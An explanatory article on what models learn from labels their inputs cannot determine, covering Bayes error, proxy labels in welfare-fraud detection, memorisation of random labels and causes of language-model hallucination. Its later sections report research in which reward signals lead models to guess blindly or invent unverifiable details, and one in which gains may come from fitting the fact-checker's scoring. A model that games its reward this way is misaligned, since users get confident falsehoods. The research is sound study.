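# What models learn when trained on labels their inputs cannot determine

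## Inputs, labels and missing information

Supervised learning builds a predictive program, called a model, from examples. Each example pairs an input, which is what the model receives when it predicts, with a label, which is the answer recorded in the dataset. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs match the recorded labels as closely as possible. Developers then test the model on examples they held back from training. Spam filters and medical image classifiers are built this way, and chatbots are partly trained this way.

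Training runs whether or not the input contains the answer. Developers have trained models to predict guilt from a face and lying from a transcript, and the training software does not stop them or warn them. The resulting model returns an answer for every input, sometimes with high measured accuracy. The basis for those answers depends on what information was missing and how the labels were produced.

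### One question, a thousand senders

Suppose a thousand people ask a chatbot, "How do I open a lock without the key?" Most have locked themselves out, some pick locks as a hobby, and thirty want to get into someone else's house. A developer wants a model that reads the message and predicts whether the sender means harm. Because the thousand inputs are identical, the model must treat them identically. It can call them all harmless or give each a 3% chance of being harmful, but it cannot pick out the thirty from that sentence alone. The thirty differ from the rest in whose door they want to open. This is a hidden variable, meaning a fact that affects the label but is absent from the input.

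Chatbots face this problem daily. Anthropic writes in its published guidance for its Claude models that Claude "typically can't verify who it is speaking with", and that a question about the tactics of child predators could come from a malicious actor or a worried parent. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive chatbots' safety restrictions, pairs a single query, how to make fire without matches, with two motives. A camper wants to learn survival skills, and a criminal wants to burn evidence.

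The "intent" column in the developer's dataset holds a word that someone put there by some procedure, not the intent itself. This creates two separate gaps. The first is between the input and the recorded label, and concerns how well anything could predict the column from the sentence. The second is between the recorded label and the target construct, meaning the thing the label is supposed to stand for, in this case an intention to do harm. If the developer fills the column with whether there was a police report within a month, it labels a burglar nobody catches as harmless and a tenant whose neighbour phoned the police as harmful. The police report is a proxy, a recorded outcome that correlates with the construct in some data but is not the construct.

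Either gap can be wide while the other is narrow. If every sender confessed fully and honestly, the resulting labels would match the construct very well but remain unpredictable from the sentence. A count of the words in each message would be perfectly predictable but would measure nothing of interest.

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, formalize this distinction. They write X for the information the model has, Z for relevant information it lacks, Y for the proxy in the data and Y* for the construct, which appears nowhere in the data. Building a predictive system then involves two steps. A measurement model connects the available records to Y*, and a prediction model maps X to the measurement model's output. Held-back test data can check only the prediction step, because there is no column of Y* to check the measurement step against. Many developers take the measurement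 step without noticing, when they choose a label. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from earlier work on child-welfare screening, which is to imagine a model that predicts the proxy with perfect accuracy and ask what worries remain, most of which concern measurement.

### Bayes error

For the gap from input to recorded label there is a standard measure. The Bayes error, or Bayes error rate (BER), is the lowest error rate that any predictor could reach on the recorded label from this input. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, write it as

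BER = E[1 − max_y P(y | x)]

Here P(y | x) is the share of cases with input x that have the label y. The best guess for x is its most common label, which is wrong for the remaining share of cases, 1 − max_y P(y | x). E averages this error rate over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. For the thousand identical questions, the error rate is 1 − 0.97 = 0.03.

An error of 3% sounds like the mark of a well-determined label, but here it is only the error of calling everyone harmless. The sentence contributes nothing. A Bayes error means little until one compares it with the error of always giving the commonest answer, so it helps to look at a case where the inputs differ. Suppose the messages come in three versions, with these invented frequencies:

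| Message | Share of all messages | Harmful senders among them | Best guess | Error of best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bare question | 80% | 3% | harmless | 3% |
| The question, plus "it's my own flat" | 15% | 1% | harmless | 1% |
| The question, plus "before the owners get back" | 5% | 60% | harmful | 40% |

The Bayes error is 0.80 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 4.55%, compared with 5.55% from calling everyone harmless. The extra words therefore allow a model of any size to remove at most about 18% of the errors. An input can fix the label completely, which makes the Bayes error zero, or leave the odds unchanged, but most labels that people care about lie somewhere between. An input can also carry information about the label without lowering the Bayes error. Mentioning one's own flat cuts the chance of harm from 3% to 1%, but the Bayes error stays the same because the best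 guess is "harmless" either way.

Bayes error depends on both the input and the label. Adding the sender's home address and the lock's address to the input lowers it. Nobody knows the true P(y | x) for a real dataset, so estimating the Bayes error is a separate problem.

### Why a label may be out of reach

When a model predicts a label badly, the cause may be the construct, the input, the model or the record-keeping, and the remedy depends on the cause.

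Some constructs have no settled value in some cases. A teenager who has just watched a heist film asks about locks out of curiosity, and might or might not try the neighbour's shed. A labeller given two boxes for intent has to tick one, but no fact about the teenager at that moment makes either correct. The same doubt applies more widely to evaluative words such as "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues cite research in which such labels varied substantially with the rater's identity, the context and the wording of the instructions. Disagreement does not prove that there is no right answer, since some raters may be wrong. But if careful raters who have all the facts still disagree, collecting more facts is unlikely to help.

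In the burglar example, by contrast, there is a fact about what the burglar intends, which the burglar knows but the sentence does not contain. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-studied parallel in social prediction. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Matthew Salganik and colleagues used a long-running study of American families to test how well machine learning could predict outcomes such as eviction, layoff and school grades from earlier survey answers. The elaborate models did about as well as simple benchmarks that used a few well-chosen variables. Many models did poorly, as one would expect if the survey lacked the deciding facts, but the cause could also be that everyone used the wrong methods. Follow-up interviews provide more direct evidence of missing information, because participants described important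 circumstances that the survey had never measured.

Sometimes the input does determine the label, but the model lacks the knowledge to work it out. If the input is a forty-digit number and the label is "prime" or "not prime", arithmetic determines the label, so the Bayes error is zero. Yet a small model with no method for testing primes will do little better than rule out numbers by their last digit. Likewise, a message that states a burglary plan in plain Hungarian is clear to anyone who speaks the language. More training data or a larger model can fix this kind of ignorance, but neither will help with the bare question about the lock. In both cases, the developer sees only that the model has stopped improving, and has to find out why by other means.

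Random labelling mistakes are a different case. The construct has a value, and the input may well determine it, but the annotator recorded the wrong label. In the simplest version, each label has a probability ρ of being replaced, independently of everything else, by one drawn at random from all C classes. Renggli and colleagues use the exact result that the Bayes error (BER) then rises by ρ(1 − 1/C − BER). With two classes and a ρ of 10%, the Bayes error for the lock question rises from 3% to 7.7%. As Renggli and colleagues acknowledge, real annotation errors are less uniform. Annotators usually make more mistakes on classes that are hard to tell apart.

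Missing information and clerical mistakes thus both raise the Bayes error, and a developer cannot tell from the number alone which is responsible. Having several people label the same input can help distinguish them. A second clerk who checks the same file will catch many of the first clerk's mistakes, and a majority vote among five clerks will catch more. But a hundred people who reread the question about the lock will know no more about the sender than the first reader did.

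### Where the labels come from

The developer has to fill the intent column from somewhere, and that choice largely decides what a model can learn from it.

The developer could take labels from outside the message, by asking the senders afterwards or matching their accounts to later burglary convictions. These labels draw on facts that the sentence lacks, which can bring them closer to the construct, although senders may lie and most burglars are never convicted. The missing facts also make the labels hard to predict. From the sentence alone, a model can learn only that about 3% of senders mean harm.

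It is cheaper to show the sentence to paid annotators and ask them what the sender probably wants. The annotators see only what the model sees, so their labels reflect how they read the sentence and cannot add information about the individual sender. If every annotator answers "harmless", the Bayes error falls to zero and the model scores 100%, but all thirty burglars are still labelled harmless. Guerdan and colleagues therefore class annotators' ratings as a proxy. Asking annotators a better question can sometimes help. The codebook in *Let Them Down Easy!* includes a category for requests that "could reasonably have either benign or malicious interpretations depending on context". The wording of the lock question largely settles whether it is ambiguous in that sense, so a model has a fair chance of learning the label "ambiguous".

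The developer might also label posts without judging them, by calling every post from a forum for burglars harmful and every post from a forum for locksmiths harmless. A model may then predict the label almost perfectly from slang, spelling and leftover formatting, because the label records only which website a post came from. If a burglar posts on the locksmiths' forum, the post is labelled harmless although the intent is the same. Some datasets for recognising criminals from photographs are also labelled by source.

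These examples show why accuracy alone is poor evidence about intent. In the lock example, the labels that most plausibly record intent are the hardest to predict, and the easiest ones are predictable because of annotators' habits or the layout of a website.

### Target variable bias and a welfare-fraud label

Public agencies rarely use labels as artificial as these. Their labels usually come from administrative records, which reflect the agencies' own past decisions. Guerdan and colleagues call systematic differences between the outcome decision-makers care about and its proxy in the data "target variable bias", and they identify five sources of it.

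Outcome measurement error is a mismatch between construct and proxy, as when re-arrest stands in for reoffending or a manager's review for job performance. It can affect any labelled dataset, including one labelled by annotators. The other four problems arise only where a decision can change the outcome that is later recorded. Intervention effects are the most direct. If a school tutors a struggling pupil and the pupil passes, the record makes similar pupils look safe without tutoring. Selective labels occur when the outcome is visible after one decision but not after another. For example, a court can observe re-arrest only among defendants it released. Selection bias compounds this problem because past decisions favoured some groups over others, and a model will perform worse on the groups whose outcomes were rarely recorded. Confounding means that something unrecorded, such as what a social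 worker heard on the phone, influenced both the decision and the outcome. Standard statistical corrections cannot fully correct for it.

Researchers have mostly studied simpler conditions. Guerdan and colleagues examined 72 experiments in which people made decisions with the help of predictive models. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the proxy as the target, gave the human and the model the same information, and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes.

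Welfare fraud detection is an example of outcome measurement error. Fraud requires intent, and a benefit claim does not record the claimant's intent. According to Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used whether a claim included an inaccuracy as its proxy for fraud. This proxy gives the same label to someone who hid their savings and someone who misread the question about savings. A model can predict that label very well without learning anything about dishonesty. Coston adds that independent investigations later found that the DWP algorithm's errors fell unevenly by age, disability and other attributes.

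Nearly a third of the DWP's estimated overpayments for 2025–26 involved no suspicion of fraud by the claimant. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) divides the total into £6.8 billion of fraud, £2.0 billion of claimant error and £1.1 billion of official error.

The department's own account of its labels is vaguer than Coston's. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record, describes a model that scores requests for an early first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The model outputs the probability that a request is fraudulent. Its target variable is "based on historic Advances outcome data", and the department withholds most other details. A fairness assessment of the same model, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if an official then refused the payment. The official reviews all the relevant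 information available and does not know that a model made the referral. However, the official's decision is about whether to pay, and it does not establish whether the claimant meant to deceive. The department also sends officials a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. This addresses the selective-labels problem, because fraud that the model missed would otherwise not appear in the data.

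Even a label that separates fraud from error may rest on an assumption about intent. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) explains that in the official statistics, suspected fraudulent intent is enough to classify an overpayment as fraud, and that statisticians assume fraud when a claimant fails to supply evidence and the claim ends. The DWP recently began to remove that assumption for Universal Credit claimants who came back and produced the missing evidence. This change alone lowered the fraud estimate for the year ending in 2025 by £130 million, although the claimants' intentions had not changed.

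One solution is to predict something more modest and name it accurately. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that the DWP told an MP in October 2026 that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and that it described its Targeted Case Reviews as checks on claims "at risk of being incorrect". IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a month later that the department was testing an AI model to choose claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. If that model learns to predict whether a claim is incorrect, the gap between label and construct is much narrower, because a reviewer with the right documents can usually establish whether a payment was wrong. The gap widens again if someone reads the score as a measure of dishonesty.

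## What training rewards when the input leaves the answer open

Training adjusts a model to lower its average loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the recorded labels. Every common loss is lowest at the label itself if the input determines the label. When the input leaves the label open, the output that minimizes the average loss depends on which loss is used, and the model can also lower its loss by using anything else in the data that happens to correlate with the label.

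### The best single answer

This time, fifty of the thousand people who send the same question about opening a lock are burglars, so the true share, p, is 0.05. The model gives a single output for all of them, q, which is its stated probability that the sender means harm.

Most classifiers and nearly all language models train on cross-entropy, also known as log loss. It charges −log q for each harmful sender and −log(1 − q) for each harmless one, so the average is

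−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative while q is below p and positive once q is above it. The lowest point is therefore at q = p, and the model does best by giving everyone 0.05. Squared error leads to the same place. Its average, p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², rearranges to

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. The average absolute error, where the error is the distance between q and the label, is p + (1 − 2p)q. When p is below one half, this average rises with q, so the best output is zero rather than p. The table gives the average loss for a few outputs, using natural logarithms.

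| Probability given to all thousand | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.240 | 0.0491 | 0.059 |
| 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.0475 | 0.095 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.2500 | 0.500 |

Statisticians call a loss strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Cross-entropy and squared error are strictly proper for yes-or-no labels, while the teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives absolute error as an example of a loss that is not. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews a theorem that a loss is strictly proper exactly when its average over all inputs is lowest only for a model that returns P(Y | X), the true label probabilities for each input. The paper also splits the expected loss into two parts. One measures how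 far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and training can bring it to zero. The other depends only on the data. For the lock question, this second part is the 0.199 in the table, and no model that sees only the sentence can have a lower expected loss on new senders.

When the label is a quantity, squared error is lowest when the model predicts the average label for each input, which may be a value that never occurs. Suppose many people ask the same question about a lock, and the model must predict how long each will take to get in. If half get in after ten minutes and the other half wait ninety for a locksmith, the prediction with the lowest squared error is fifty minutes, which is wrong for all of them.

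Many applications need a decision instead of a probability, and developers usually judge those decisions by counting errors. By that measure, the best classifier picks the most common class for each input. It therefore calls every lock request harmless, is wrong 5% of the time (the Bayes error) and finds no burglars. Moving the cut-off can't separate the burglars from everyone else, because all thousand requests have the same score and any cut-off flags all of them or none. If missing a burglar is more than nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to flag everyone, including the 950 people who mean no harm.

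Networks tend to find this kind of constant answer early, even when the input carries information. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) trained simple linear networks and small image classifiers on a task with nested categories. At first the outputs matched the average label for every input, and later they began to vary with the input. People who learned the task over three days showed a similar early bias. Training on the lock question has no later stage, because the input carries no information about the answer.

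### Lowercase letters as a proxy

Suppose the developer now wants more burglars' messages to train on and goes back to labelling by source, with 500 messages from the burglars' forum and 500 from the locksmiths'. Users of the burglars' forum happen to type mostly without capitals, so 80% of the harmful messages are in lowercase, compared with 10% of the harmless ones (these figures are invented).

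| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All lowercase | 400 | 50 |
| With capitals | 100 | 450 |

If letter case is the only difference the model can use, cross-entropy is lowest when the model assigns a probability of harm of 400/450, or 0.89, to lowercase messages and 100/550, or 0.18, to the others. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies 850 of the 1,000 messages correctly. It will also be right about 85% of the time on held-back messages from the same two forums. The model is correct about this dataset, where 89% of lowercase messages are harmful.

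The developer then connects the model to a chatbot, where 5% of senders mean harm and letter case is unrelated to intent. If 300 of the next 1,000 people write in lowercase, the model flags all 300, of whom 15 are burglars, and lets the other 35 burglars through. Flagged messages are harmful 5% of the time, as often as random messages, yet the model still assigns 0.89 to each of them.

Two things changed between the forums and the chatbot. Burglars became rarer, and the link between burglary and lowercase disappeared. If only the base rate had changed, the share of harmful messages among the flagged ones would be

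(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

The fall from 89% to 30% comes from the base rate, and a developer who knows the true rate can correct for it with this formula. The fall from 30% to 5% comes from the broken link. No formula applied to the forum data can correct for that, because nothing in the data shows that the habit is specific to a forum rather than common among burglars in general. Any dataset in which each class comes from a different source carries this risk.

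Experimental evidence suggests that networks reproduce such links without being explicitly trained to. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained an image network to predict a single attribute from photographs of celebrities, which it did with about 80% accuracy. The dataset also included other attributes, such as sex and blond hair, which the network never received as labels. On new photographs, the network's answers co-occurred with these other attributes in nearly the same proportions as the true labels did. Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that this holds for any feature that the type of network could learn to recognise, provided the network has fitted its training labels completely. This would include letter case, which would be easy to learn.

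### A perfectly predictable label about dialect

The developer could avoid the forums by taking messages from the chatbot's own users and paying annotators to judge them. In a constructed example, one user in five writes in a dialect that the annotators associate with crime, and the annotators mark every message in that dialect harmful and every other message harmless. Real annotators would be less uniform.

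The text now fully determines the recorded label, so a model that recognises the dialect can bring the cross-entropy almost to zero and score 100% on held-out data. If burglars are equally common among speakers and non-speakers of the dialect, then the model flags 200 of 1,000 users, 10 of whom are burglars, and passes the other 40 burglars as harmless. The hit rate is again 5%, but the model now assigns a probability near 0 or 1 to every user.

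The lowercase model's accuracy will drop on fresh messages from the chatbot, so a developer can expose it by testing on them, even with fallible labels. Fresh messages will not expose the dialect model if the same annotators label them. A larger model trained on more data would reproduce the annotators' rule more faithfully. Only a check that uses information about what the senders wanted could reveal the problem.

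### Fitting labels at random

So far the model has treated messages in groups, such as all those written in lowercase. But real messages seldom repeat word for word. One has a typing error and another names a make of lock. If every training message is unique, each appears with only one label, and a model can push its average training loss below 0.199, all the way to zero, by outputting 1 for the fifty burglars' messages and 0 for the rest. The differences between messages can be unrelated to intent, as long as they let the model tell the messages apart and store a label for each.

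Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that standard networks can fit labels that have no relation to their inputs. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained several networks without changing the settings. An Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures and 9.78% on new ones, where guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures and a thousand classes, a larger version matched 95.20% of the random labels. Networks could also fit random labels for pictures made of pure noise. Training took longer than with true labels, but only by a small constant factor.

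In those experiments, some networks fitted the random labels despite standard methods for discouraging memorisation, but AlexNet did not. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only part of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and their error on new pictures rose steadily with the share of random labels until it reached 90%, the rate expected from guessing.

Low training loss is therefore not evidence that an input contains the answer. Held-back examples reveal memorisation, though not the lowercase shortcut. A network that has memorised the fifty burglars has no stored label for a new sender.

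Another experiment by Nakkiran and Bansal suggests that the model may not give that sender the most common class, even though doing so would keep its errors at 5%. They sorted CIFAR-10 pictures into animals and objects, relabelled 30% of the cats as objects, and trained a network until it matched every label. The network then called roughly 30% of new cats objects, while it handled other animals almost normally. Calling every cat an animal would have minimized its errors, since 70% of cats carried that label. In effect, the network drew its answers at random from P(Y | X) instead of choosing the most likely one. This behaviour disappeared when they stopped training early, and also in a simpler type of network that could not tell cats from dogs.

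If a model behaved this way on lock questions with varied but uninformative wording, it would flag about 5% of new senders. That would match the share of burglars, but each flagged sender would have only a 5% chance of being one. The overall error would be 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, nearly twice the 5% error from calling everyone harmless. Nakkiran and Bansal saw a similar pattern in a network trained on ordinary ImageNet labels. It classed 20.9% of dogs as terriers, close to the true 22.4%, but misjudged whether a dog was a terrier about 9% of the time.

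### What random labels leave behind

A network that has fitted random labels may have learned something about the pictures, though nothing about how labels depend on them. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained networks on 20,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures and then trained them further on 25,000 different ones. In many settings these networks learned the second set faster than a fresh network did, whether the new labels were real or random. Training tends to enlarge a network's weights, which can itself speed up later learning, but the advantage remained when they scaled the weights back before the second round.

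The network's first layer explains part of the faster training. Pictures vary more in some directions than in others, for instance more in overall brightness than in fine texture, and statisticians call these directions principal components. Maennel and colleagues proved for an idealised distribution of inputs that training on random labels aligns the variation among first-layer weights with the principal components of the data. They found nearly the same alignment with real photographs. To test whether this alignment caused the faster training, they drew random first-layer weights with the same pattern of variation and gave them to a small untrained network. This recovered almost all of the gain.

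Training on random labels could also slow down later training. With a different starting scale for the weights and a different number of random classes, the later layers became so specialised to the first set of pictures that many of their units stopped responding to new ones. The effect was weaker in wider networks. The experiments also give developers a reason for caution when a model has orderly filters or adapts quickly to a new task. These show that the model picked up regularities in its inputs, which it can do even when the labels are meaningless.

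### How much a model can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) later measured memorisation in bits. They trained GPT-style language models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, so the models could improve their predictions only by memorising the sequences. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). On real text, models memorised details of individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then increasingly learned patterns that many passages share.

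Labels take up little of that room. If 5% of senders mean harm, recording one sender's intent takes 0.29 bits on average. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how many random labels very small language models could store for short inputs, and found a lower rate of about 0.8 bits per parameter. Even at that rate, a model with about 365,000 parameters could hold the intent labels of a million lock requests, and current language models have billions. The estimate is rough because Song and Ye's inputs were only four tokens long, but it suggests that lack of room will rarely stop a model from memorising an intent column.

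Developers often adapt a large model by freezing it and training a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) found that adapters store 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. When the data far exceeded an adapter's capacity, the adapter sometimes finished training with no measurable information about any single sequence.

The training method also matters, and supervised training transmits arbitrary labels especially well. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the answers of some training records that the questions did not reveal. Supervised training, which shows the model each recorded answer, stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that only scores answers the model itself produces, stored none, because the model hardly ever produced a secret by chance and so never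 received a reward for one.

Networks also develop this ability when the labels are correct. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) assigned every ImageNet picture an arbitrary extra label and trained one added layer to predict it from the internal state of a network that was learning only the true classes. By the end, the added layer got about 70% of the arbitrary labels right, which it could not do on an untrained network. The trained network represented individual pictures distinctly enough for almost any label to be attached to them.

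Becker and colleagues then penalised the network for making this possible. Accuracy on new pictures rose by 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100, a smaller collection with a hundred classes. They suggest that memorising helps when a dataset contains only a few examples of some kinds of picture, because remembering one unusual chair helps the network recognise the next one like it. That benefit depends on a real connection between picture and label, so remembering which misspelt question about locks came from a burglar does not help with the next misspelt question.

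### Rules underneath false labels

A network can memorise false labels and still learn the true rule. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on four-digit sums, 5% of which had false answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The researchers focused on the first digit of the answer. Early in training, the models gave the correct digit even for nearly all of the falsely labelled sums, whose correct answers they had never seen. Later they switched to the false answers for those sums but still added new sums correctly. Even then, the researchers could read the correct digit from a middle layer for about half of the falsely labelled sums, and the false digit appeared mainly at the last layer.

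Networks do not always fit correct labels before false ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock, and found that they fitted the false labels first. They attribute this to updating the network on the whole dataset at once, which can give false labels more influence early in training. Song and Ye found that the time a model needed to memorise random labels depended almost entirely on how much of its capacity the labels filled, so larger models memorised faster. On modular division, some small models learned the rule without memorising first, although they could have stored every answer.

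A network can learn a correct rule even when most of its training labels are false. In Liu and Lu's experiments on addition, up to 80% of the training labels were false, which made the networks' raw answers less accurate. But the weights that carried out the addition followed a regular wave pattern, and when Liu and Lu kept only the dominant wave in each unit, accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) reports a less complete recovery for image networks trained on partly shuffled labels. Simple classifiers applied to the inner layers usually recognised new pictures better than the network's own output did. Ketha and Ramaswamy could often transfer this advantage to the output by editing the last layer's weights, without further training.

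These recoveries all rely on a rule that connects inputs to correct labels. Two numbers determine their sum, and a photograph usually shows its subject, so the false labels only obscure an answer that the input contains. No such rule connects the wording of the lock question to the asker's intent, so the most that anyone could recover from a network that memorised the fifty burglars is the base rate of 5%. In the dialect example, the rule that could be recovered is the one the annotators applied.

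## Language models trained on answers they do not know

A question that asks for the birthday of a person identified by full name usually has one correct answer, but a language model that has never read the date cannot answer it. Better reasoning would not help, because a name gives no information about the day someone was born. If a developer trains the model on that question, the recorded answer is as unpredictable to the model as the sender's intent was from the question about the lock. The difference is that the missing date may be in a document the model could have read.

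Developers routinely train language models on answers the models do not know. They first pretrain a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of example questions and answers. The people who write those answers do not know exactly which facts the model learned in pretraining, so some of the answers depend on facts it lacks. Training on these examples affects how the model hallucinates, or produces plausible but false statements.

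### One guess for all unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed an account of what a model learns from these examples. They call a question unfamiliar if it requires concepts beyond the pretrained model's knowledge. For a familiar question, pretraining has often already linked the question to its answer, and fine-tuning can build on that link. For an unfamiliar one, the model can still lower its loss by learning what sort of answer such questions tend to have. The best it can do without using the question is

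P_unf(y) = arg min over P(y) of Σ L(P(y), sᵢ)

The sum runs over only the unfamiliar examples. L is the loss, and sᵢ is the target answer or the reward function for example i. P(y) is a single probability distribution over answers that does not depend on the question. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and hypothesise that the model learns it during fine-tuning and falls back on it whenever it is later given an unfamiliar question.

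With cross-entropy, the blind guess is the mix of labels among the unfamiliar examples, just as the best single output for the lock question was the share of burglars. This mix can differ greatly from the one in the whole dataset. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 800 familiar questions with their true answers and 200 unfamiliar ones labelled "I don't know". Only 20% of the dataset has that label, but the blind guess gives it a probability of 100%. The model can learn to answer familiar questions and say "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones only if something inside it distinguishes the two. Kang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models' internal states reflect uncertainty.

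### Changing the labels on unfamiliar examples

To test the hypothesis, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, several times, changing only the labels on the unfamiliar examples. One set of experiments used MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by how little probability the pretrained model gave to the correct option.

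In one version of the training data, the target letters were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, the targets for familiar questions were still spread evenly, but half of the unfamiliar questions had the target B and half had C. Both resulting models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions drifted towards an even spread and the second's towards half B and half C, whichever letter was correct.

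The researchers ran a similar comparison on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers. They sampled twelve answers to each question from the pretrained model and classed the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. A model fine-tuned on the true answers gave wrong answers more often as test questions became less familiar. When they relabelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", the model increasingly abstained instead. In a control, they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions. That model abstained no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, so the selective abstention came from which questions carried the label rather than how many did.

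The MMLU results are stronger evidence than the TriviaQA results that models guess without regard to the question. On TriviaQA, the researchers sorted outputs into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which does not show whether the wrong answers came from one fixed distribution or varied with the question, for example by naming a river when asked about a river.

### Rewards for guessing and abstaining

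Under reinforcement learning, the blind guess becomes whatever response earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave models +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and added the option to abstain. A random guess among four options then earns

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

Guessing is better when abstaining loses 3 points, the same as a wrong answer, but abstaining is better when it scores 0. On unfamiliar MMLU questions, the trained models guessed at random under the first reward and abstained under the second. The same split appeared on TriviaQA, where a blind guess is almost never right and so scores barely more than −3 on average.

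The reward also sets how confident a model should be before it answers. An answer with probability p of being correct earns an average reward of 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3. When abstaining earns 0, answering has a higher average reward only if p is above 60%.

### Conservative reward models

Checking every response is slow and expensive for long texts such as biographies, so developers often train a reward model to score another model's outputs during training. A reward model can also be given unfamiliar material. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to output 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. Half of the familiar examples were correct, while the unfamiliar examples were all correct for some models and all incorrect for others. On unfamiliar test examples, the first group's scores drifted towards 1 and the second group's towards 0, regardless of whether the answer was true.

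If a reward model gives unfamiliar material a default score near 1, reinforcement learning will encourage a model to invent details that the reward model cannot check. To avoid this, Kang and colleagues built what they call conservative reward models, which give unfamiliar material low scores. They sampled texts from a fine-tuned version of the pretrained model that the reward model would start from, then labelled the texts for accuracy. Because the two models have the same gaps in knowledge, the texts about unfamiliar subjects contained mostly errors and received low scores. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on texts from GPT-3.5, which may state true facts that Llama 2 7B does not know.

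| Training method | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Models trained with either reward model produced about the same number of true facts, so the low default does not appear to have discouraged true statements. The conservative reward model mainly reduced the number of false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog, while the conservatively trained one mentioned only short films with puppets. The same automated fact-checker, FActScore, supplied both the training labels and the final measurements, so part of the gain could come from fitting its scoring patterns.

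### False facts from true text

Fine-tuning cannot fully explain hallucination, because pretraining already produces false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts, none of them in the right season. They argue that a model would make such errors even if every sentence in its pretraining data were true.

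Their proof turns a language model into a classifier. Take a set of true statements and an equal number of random false ones, and call a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures a form of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in text. Training with cross-entropy tends to keep δ small. When facts follow a pattern, as in spelling, the classifier can do well and the bound allows a low error rate. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the classifier fails on those that were not in its training data.

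For such arbitrary facts, a calibrated model's rate of false output is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data. That share estimates how often fresh text would mention a fact the model has never seen. A calibrated model has to produce such statements about as often as real text does, but it can only guess their content. Suppose the data contain a hundred million birthday statements, and 20% of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once. With δ at zero, the full theorem guarantees a false-statement rate of at least about 18%. Hallucination is still not inevitable, because a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, though it is a very poor model of text.

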